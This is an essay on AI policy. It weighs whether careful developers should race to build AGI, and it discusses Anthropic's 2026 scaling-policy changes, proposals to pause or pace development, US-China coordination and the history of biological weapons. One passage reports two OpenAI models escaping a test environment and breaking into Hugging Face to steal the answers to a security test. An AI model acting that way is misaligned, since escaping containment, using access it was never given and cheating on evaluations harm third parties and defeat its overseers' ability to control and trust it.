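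In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. It kept the safeguards it already had, but turned the most demanding future ones into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said it made little sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

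The argument that a careful developer should reach AGI first also applies to that developer's own safety rules. If the world is safer with Anthropic near the front, then Anthropic has a reason to avoid any precaution that would make it fall behind. The more important a company thinks its own presence is, the more risk it can justify taking to stay in the race.

Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defends the change, which he led. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had passed one of the higher thresholds could have forced a long pause, with little benefit to the public if nobody else stopped. He says this put "an enormous amount of pressure" on staff to conclude that models had not passed the thresholds. He doesn't think staff made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure. He also thinks the old policy required something impossible, since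 nobody yet knows how to protect a model from the most capable government hackers.

Karnofsky's argument is strongest against rules that nobody would follow. Williams and Freund, who study AI governance, had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They disliked the revision at first, then decided admitting the constraints was better than keeping a promise the company would break. They also welcomed its new commitment to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. But they think dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

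Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. A commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled that Anthropic employees had described the policy as an explicit commitment and invited people to hold the company to it. Karnofsky agrees that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

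The revision alone doesn't settle whether Anthropic is careful, because a careful company surrounded by careless ones might have made the same change, and so might an ordinary company that found its promise too hard to keep. But under the revision, Anthropic's willingness to stop depends on what its competitors do. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators. If each company waits for the others to become safer first, they may all keep waiting, as in the assurance game.

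### Turning a lead into safety

A lead makes AGI safer only if the leader is willing to slow down and has useful safety work to do in the extra time. How much that time helps depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. Anthropic described three scenarios in a 2023 essay. If AI is easy to make safe, a careful leader adds little. If it is hard but possible, a lead gives researchers time to find and test solutions. If it is practically impossible, no lead is long enough, and the careful developer's job is to produce convincing evidence of the danger so that everyone stops. The argument for finishing first is therefore strongest if making AI safe is hard but possible.

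Anthropic also wrote that it should always act as though it might be in the pessimistic scenario until it had enough evidence that it wasn't. This is hard to reconcile with building ever more powerful models, unless those models are the best way to get the evidence. That evidence can take a long time to gather, as Anthropic found when it assessed the risk from biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which makes it hard to argue that they are safe but doesn't prove that they are dangerous. A longer laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

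The 2026 policy has an appendix on competitors, with two commitments to delay:

- If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that could greatly speed up the work of top research teams, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
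- If all competitors with such models can make a strong case for their safety, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless rival, which is when people think a careful developer is most needed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, also includes an appendix on competitors.

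This gap is understandable, because a company that slowed down in a close race might lose. Karnofsky thinks that some companies not far behind would treat a pause by the leaders as an opportunity. But if Anthropic can't risk delaying in a close race, finishing slightly ahead will add little to the safety that its ordinary precautions already provide. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay training its next model suggests that it may be more willing to use a lead than its policy requires.

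Leads may also become longer. In an essay from early 2026, Amodei wrote that AI was writing much of Anthropic's code and substantially speeding up its work on the next generation of models. If the leader gains most from this speedup, it could have more time to spend on safety. But if progress is faster, each month of delay would also seem to sacrifice more of it.

### How rivals respond

The best evidence for the Race to the Top is that other companies adopted policies like Anthropic's. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within a few months of the first Responsible Scaling Policy, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies in all. Some also copied Anthropic's filters against requests for help with biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union have since required large developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks.

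Dubach points out that similar policies don't prove Anthropic caused the other companies to adopt theirs, since they all faced the same pressure from regulators. Karnofsky developed the idea for these policies in 2023 with METR, an organization that tests AI models, and they promoted it to companies, so some might have adopted it even if Anthropic had never existed. Anthropic probably made adoption easier for the others by going first, but nobody knows by how much.

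Rivals can also follow a company that weakens its safety commitments. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their own without adding anything in return. An influential company that lowers its standards may do more damage than a less influential one.

The evidence that careful developers speed up their rivals is just as mixed. Just before OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was planning "massive counteroffers" to its recruits, and OpenAI raised its founding team's salaries by $100,000 the day after it opened. Musk wanted the new laboratory to have "a high sense of urgency". The fight over staff shows that OpenAI was competing from its first day, though such a fight doesn't necessarily make anyone less careful.

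Anthropic's founders sped up the field before they left OpenAI. They worked out how reliably AI improves with more data and computing power, and led the project that built GPT-3, an early large language model. Carlsmith agrees that the company's researchers played a meaningful part in accelerating AI.

Anthropic tried to avoid starting a race with its release of Claude. Amodei said that in 2022 the company wasn't sure it wanted to be the one to "kick off a race". OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, Google announced a rival chatbot a little over two months later, and Anthropic had begun to deploy Claude by March 2023. Defenders can say that the race would have started without Anthropic, so the company deserves little blame. Critics can answer that OpenAI was supposed to be the safer alternative to Google, and that ChatGPT's release made Google hurry.

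Neither side can reliably estimate these effects, and in the example the difference between helping and harming was only half a percentage point. Anthropic's defenders have good reason to think that the company has improved some of its rivals' practices, but much less evidence that the improvement outweighs the extra speed.

### Whether benign developers should hold back

Some writers think careful developers should worry less about moving too fast. Jean-Paul Van Belle argues in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* that people with dubious aims are already at the front of the race and will continue largely unhindered, so he wants benign developers to act as a counterbalance. He compares the situation to the wartime debate among American scientists over whether to build the atomic bomb before Germany did, though he also thinks AGI could do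 enormous good.

An AGI can act as a counterbalance without being the first one built. In 2016 Brockman suggested that many AI agents of roughly equal ability could keep any one bad actor in check. This is a reasonable answer to Musk's fear of a dictator, since a second powerful system might help people resist the first. It is a worse answer to the fear that developers will lose control of their systems, because each additional AGI could also escape. Brockman's suggestion also assumes that defending against a powerful AI is about as easy as attacking with one.

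Carlsmith defends working at Anthropic while accepting most of the case against it. He believes the company has a serious chance of causing or helping to cause human extinction, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. In his view, the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence don't currently justify the danger, and the only viable justification for trying to build it is that someone else may do so anyway. He would support an enforceable agreement that nobody build it until people understand much better how to do so safely.

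Carlsmith's position is consistent, although one reader replied that his post was a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic. He thinks a wiser world would stop every company, but in this one some rivals would continue whatever Anthropic did. He also thinks Anthropic can do useful things that outsiders can't, such as testing the most advanced models, sharing evidence of danger and showing that good practices are practical.

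These reasons do more to show that building is permissible than that it is a duty. Carlsmith isn't sure that Anthropic does more good than harm, and he thinks it may at some point have reason to drop out and work only on safety research or advocacy. Even if the company lowers the risk somewhat, its employees might lower it more in government or at an independent institute. The same reader suggested that Carlsmith himself could achieve more by campaigning for an international treaty. A defender of the duty would also have to rule out those alternatives to show that Carlsmith or Anthropic must build.

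### How a developer could find out that it is not careful

Careless developers usually believe they are careful too, so better evidence of care would be actions that careless developers seldom take. Suppose that careful developers delay a valuable model after a worrying test 60% of the time, and careless ones do so 20% of the time. If a developer initially has a 50% chance of being careful, a delay raises that chance to 75%, and going ahead lowers it to 33%.

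A developer that loosens its rules just before they would constrain it should also doubt itself. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter level of safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who might steal a model. It explained that the main danger came from large numbers of people misusing the model, which they could do more easily by tricking it than by stealing it. This may have been a sensible correction. But if a company's corrections nearly always make its next release easier, good reasons for each one are not enough to remove the doubt.

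Another warning sign would be if the company regularly estimated risks to be lower than outsiders did after seeing the same evidence. Anthropic requires outside review of its risk reports only in narrow circumstances, so Williams and Freund say it will mostly be "grading its own homework". Amodei says the company has since begun working with independent evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. Their judgments will be most informative if they can publish disagreements and have no financial interest in the outcome. A commenter on Carlsmith's post asked why someone whose work might show that a model was unsafe should own shares that could then lose value. Carlsmith acknowledged the risk of distorted incentives and planned to keep his finances secure enough that he could leave.

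Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI because they no longer trusted its leaders with the technology, and outsiders were right to treat their departure as evidence about OpenAI. If senior safety researchers left Anthropic for the same reason, its leaders should take this as seriously as they expected others to take their own departure.

Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely. But the case for a careful developer could fail long before that. Even if safe AI is possible and Anthropic is safer than every one of its rivals, it could still increase the total risk by making them hurry.

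## Slowing down, coordinating and building less: the options between building and refusing

A company that finds it is making its rivals hurry can, without closing down, build later, build something narrower, keep a dangerous model inside the laboratory, promise to stop if others do, or work for an agreement that binds everyone. Premise 5 of the duty-to-build argument, that no safer option would do, is false if any of these would prevent the harm at less risk. People who say "if we don't build it, they will" have often compared building only with giving up.

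Amodei rejects a pause but wants AI development to slow down. He thereby answers people who want a complete halt, but he also concedes that building slowly is safer than building at full speed. So on his own view, Anthropic can have at most a duty to build slowly.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. The commenter argued that stopping would be a mistake if AI has about an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic develops it quickly, but only 60% when a rival does.

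Suppose that a country faces the same odds but can also pause and offer its rival a deal. With a deal, the chance of a good outcome is 90%. If the talks fail, the country resumes with a smaller lead and a 78% chance. If the chance of a deal is *s*, pausing first is better when 90*s* + 78(1 − *s*) is greater than 80, which means *s* is above about 17%. If a failed pause left only a 70% chance of a good outcome, the chance of a deal would have to be above 50%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the decision depends on how likely a deal is and how much a failed pause lowers the chance of a good outcome, both of which are left out when comparing only 80% with 60%.

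### What one actor can do alone

| Option | Can one actor take it alone? | What depends on others |
|---|---|---|
| Build later | Yes | Whether rivals overtake it in the meantime |
| Build narrower systems | Yes | Whether someone else builds general ones |
| Research without deploying | Yes | Whether rivals release similar models |
| Promise to stop if others do | It can make the promise | Whether the others stop and can prove it |
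| Work for an enforceable agreement | It can do the work | Whether enough others sign and comply |

Narrower systems could provide some of the benefits that people expect from AGI. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins, which helps researchers look for drugs, but it cannot write software or run a company. Anyone who says we must build AGI to cure diseases has to explain why narrow tools would not be enough or would be much too slow. They may well be slower, since a general system could work on every step from the first idea to the clinical trial. Some narrow tools are also dangerous, such as one that helps people design viruses. And a medical tool does not address the argument for building AGI because an authoritarian state might build it first.

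Anthropic tried something close to research without deployment in April 2026, when it withheld its model Mythos Preview from release. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) says the model could find more than 10,000 weaknesses in supposedly secure networks. Defenders could still benefit from the unreleased model. Anthropic's June 2026 statement, *When AI builds itself*, says it found so many serious flaws in important software that fixing them became harder than finding them.

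But a model can do harm before anyone releases it. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a security test. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that one of the two was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the prototype.

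Unreleased models can also speed up the race. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its own software, and the company was using Mythos Preview in research. A laboratory that keeps its best model to itself and uses it to build the next one may accelerate AI more than a laboratory that only sells a chatbot. A developer that withholds a model to lower the risk therefore also has to limit its own use of that model.

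### From a conditional promise to a six-week delay

In its June statement, Anthropic wrote that slowing AI down would probably be good if it could be done effectively. A single laboratory could pause immediately, but this would mainly change who was in front. Anthropic expected to slow down or stop for a while if the other leading developers did the same and there were a reliable way to check compliance. Quartz reported that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told CNN he was driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake.

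The promise required nothing of Anthropic until others acted. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public days before, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, which is a reason to look closely at the terms. Conditional promises can leave every company waiting for the others. Companies could avoid this by signing a promise that takes effect on a fixed date if every named rival has also signed, so that nobody has to go first. Anthropic's version had no date and no list of rivals, though the company acknowledged that a credible pause has to specify what starts it, what ends it, and who decides.

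Employees of AI companies began signing a petition called "Pacing the Frontier" in July, and it had nearly 1,400 signatures by September. The signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing AI that builds other AI, but they did not yet ask any company to slow down. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped with the wording, according to Axios.

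In September, Amodei proposed a plan with three steps:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety work and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

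Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, but the other two need partners. Amodei also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive people or act on their own, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling dangerous AI. He thinks today's models are a "gold mine" for such research, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, delaying development is more useful now than it would have been in 2023.

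Neither government accepted the idea of slowing down. Trump answered that America was ahead of China. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson criticized "fearmongering" and "vicious competition", but said all parties should work together on AI (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). At the end of the month, Trump persuaded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to sign a one-page accord. It calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, but leaves companies to police themselves. Trump called it "morally binding" and Amodei "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

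In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to align the model better and protect it from theft. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would postpone the training run further if necessary. It also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later models (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

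The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time these measures would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median figures, most of them very uncertain:

| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | AI fully automates AI research about 2 weeks later, and nearly all office work about 4 weeks later |
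| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants the law to require | About 2 months later, and 3.5 to 5 months later |

The six-week delay gains so little time because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. A waiting period has more effect because it slows the process by which each model helps build the next. Lifland thinks the 2-to-3-day figure is slightly too low.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was comparing the delay with Anthropic's lead, while Lifland was estimating when dangerous capabilities would arrive. Neither approach measures how much safer the next model will be. If the extra weeks let Anthropic stop a thief from copying the model, the delay would be worth much more than three days. But it would provide almost none of the year or two that Amodei wants.

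Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic was simply between training runs. The evaluators now working inside the company could check this, which is a good reason to take the first step of Amodei's plan before the others.

### Whether a pause is feasible, and whom it would help

Some opponents of a pause argue that nobody could enforce one. Anthropic itself says that companies can hide a training run far more easily than a country can hide a missile silo. The chips have many ordinary uses, and whoever cheats may take the lead. Governments have built inspection systems before, including one for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but it took them decades. Goldstein adds that a pause would need the help of chip manufacturers and of China, which Anthropic's June statement never mentioned. According to Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen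 to Slow AI Development?* (2026), some people argue that the president could use antitrust law to block even an agreement among American companies.

Others object that a pause would help whoever ignored it. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said the United States could not have a moratorium without losing its edge to China. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, quotes his remarks alongside Chinese experts who see calls for a slowdown as another way to contain their country. Amodei gave them some grounds for this view, because his essay proposing coordination also called for continued limits on selling chips to China.

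Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that America can slow down without falling behind. In his view, its real advantage is its computing power, about nine times China's, rather than its research lead of only a few months. One leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, but he estimates that this could still let it do research 1.9 times as fast. It could therefore match its rival's speed with less than a third of its own computers and use the rest for safety, security or serving customers. Slowing down might not even delay progress much. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of these.

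Parrack's argument depends on America's computing advantage lasting. That advantage could shrink if China pooled its computers while American companies kept theirs apart, or if export controls failed and China got more chips. The argument is also about slowing research, so it gives less support to halting it completely. Still, it is a good answer to people who assume that any American delay gives China the lead.

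Lifland thinks an American slowdown would not be enough. He expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, and America's lead over China is much shorter than that. He therefore wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that the United States is serious. He would then have American negotiators try very hard to get an international agreement.

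A pause that America can end still gives China a reason to negotiate, despite the objection that it gives China what it wants before the talks begin. It is also better evidence of good faith than a speech. Time is the harder problem, because Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A complete pause could use up that lead before diplomats had agreed on how to inspect data centers.

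In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He also points out that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to race. To that extent, Anthropic helps create the competition that makes a pause seem infeasible.

### The renunciation of biological weapons

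In 1963 the biologist Matthew Meselson, then a government adviser, visited Fort Detrick, where the US Army developed biological weapons. An officer told him that the army made anthrax because it would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was an excellent reason to stop. He says in the Statecraft interview *How to Ban Biological Weapons* that the United States wanted strategic weapons to be so expensive that hardly anyone else could afford them, and that introducing a cheap one would only hurt the country.

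President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in November 1969, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same, and gave up toxin weapons a few months later. Britain had already drafted a treaty, and in 1972 many countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Biological Weapons Convention. It banned the weapons but did not provide for routine inspections.

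The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention from the start. Its secret program grew to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in Biopreparat, an organization that pretended to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Ken Alibek, who had helped run the program, later wrote that he and his colleagues never believed the Americans had given up their own weapons.

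Opponents of unilateral restraint can fairly conclude that some rivals won't follow a good example, and that a government can break an uninspected treaty for 20 years. Alibek's account also suggests that giving something up does little to reassure a rival who can't verify it. Supporters can reply that the United States was right to stop even though the Soviet Union cheated, because the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and the Soviet program never gave Moscow the power to dominate anyone. They can also point out that nobody can show the Soviet program would have been smaller if America had kept its own.

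Neither side can apply the case directly to AI. The United States gave up little by renouncing biological weapons. According to Statecraft's interview, Fort Detrick struggled to interest any of the armed services in them because commanders could not predict their effects. Companies and armies do want advanced AI. Cheating could also be more rewarding with AI, since a secret system could speed up research on its successor, while a secret stock of anthrax does not help anyone make better anthrax.

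Meselson's original argument does apply to AI. A frontier model is very expensive to develop but much cheaper to steal or imitate, so the first country to build a dangerous one may make such a model affordable for everyone else.

Meselson still thinks that a treaty without inspections is better than none. A former Soviet negotiator told him that when officials meet to discuss a secret program, somebody from the foreign ministry may ask what will happen if other countries find out. That risk evidently didn't stop the Soviet program, but it might discourage a government with less to gain. Meselson also warns that useless inspections can be worse than none, because they show how easy it is to cheat.

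Later attempts to add inspections to the convention failed. Meselson blames a drug industry association that opposed them, although the head of Merck, a large drug company, told him he would have welcomed them. AI negotiators may find it easier to get agreement on inspections, since some leading AI companies are asking for inspectors.

### A duty that everyone can fulfil

If the United States and China both act on a duty to build AGI first, each makes the other's task harder, because only one competitor can be first. All competitors can fulfil a duty to seek an agreement, and each makes the task easier for the others by acting on it. The two countries only have to prefer a world in which both hold back to one in which both race, and they can do so without deciding which of them is the more careful developer.

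Governments and companies can each begin without the other's permission. A government can pay for research on verification, which Leicht and Singer describe as still in its infancy. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the existing talks with China to write joint guidelines on managing rapid AI progress and to prepare ways of checking compliance. The two governments have already taken one small step, as the White House has moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A company can admit evaluators and publish the exact conditions under which it would stop.

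A government can also pretend to fulfill this duty by negotiating while racing as fast as before. One test is whether it would accept its own offer in the other side's position. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never agree to stay in second place permanently, and that America must be ready to use threats to encourage a mutual deal. If he is right about China, an offer that preserved America's lead forever would not be a serious attempt at agreement. Another test is whether a government has given anything up, for instance by letting foreign inspectors into its data centers before the other side does.

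If serious attempts at talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to reach superintelligence whatever happens, Lifland thinks the United States should resume development, but as slowly as it can without losing to China. It should also try to slow China down. This is far from a duty to build as fast as possible, because it allows only as much speed as China's progress makes necessary. The United States would therefore need good intelligence about what China is doing.

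The fallback also assumes that losing to China would be worse than the danger from America's own AI. A breakdown in talks would not make that AI safer. If it were likely to escape human control, building it would still be wrong, because premise 4 of the argument would be false. The government would then have to find other ways to protect its people, such as better defenses against cyberattacks and tighter controls on chips.

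Failure need not be final either. Leicht and Singer note that China's position may change once its companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. A country that had resumed building would then have a duty to make its rival another offer.
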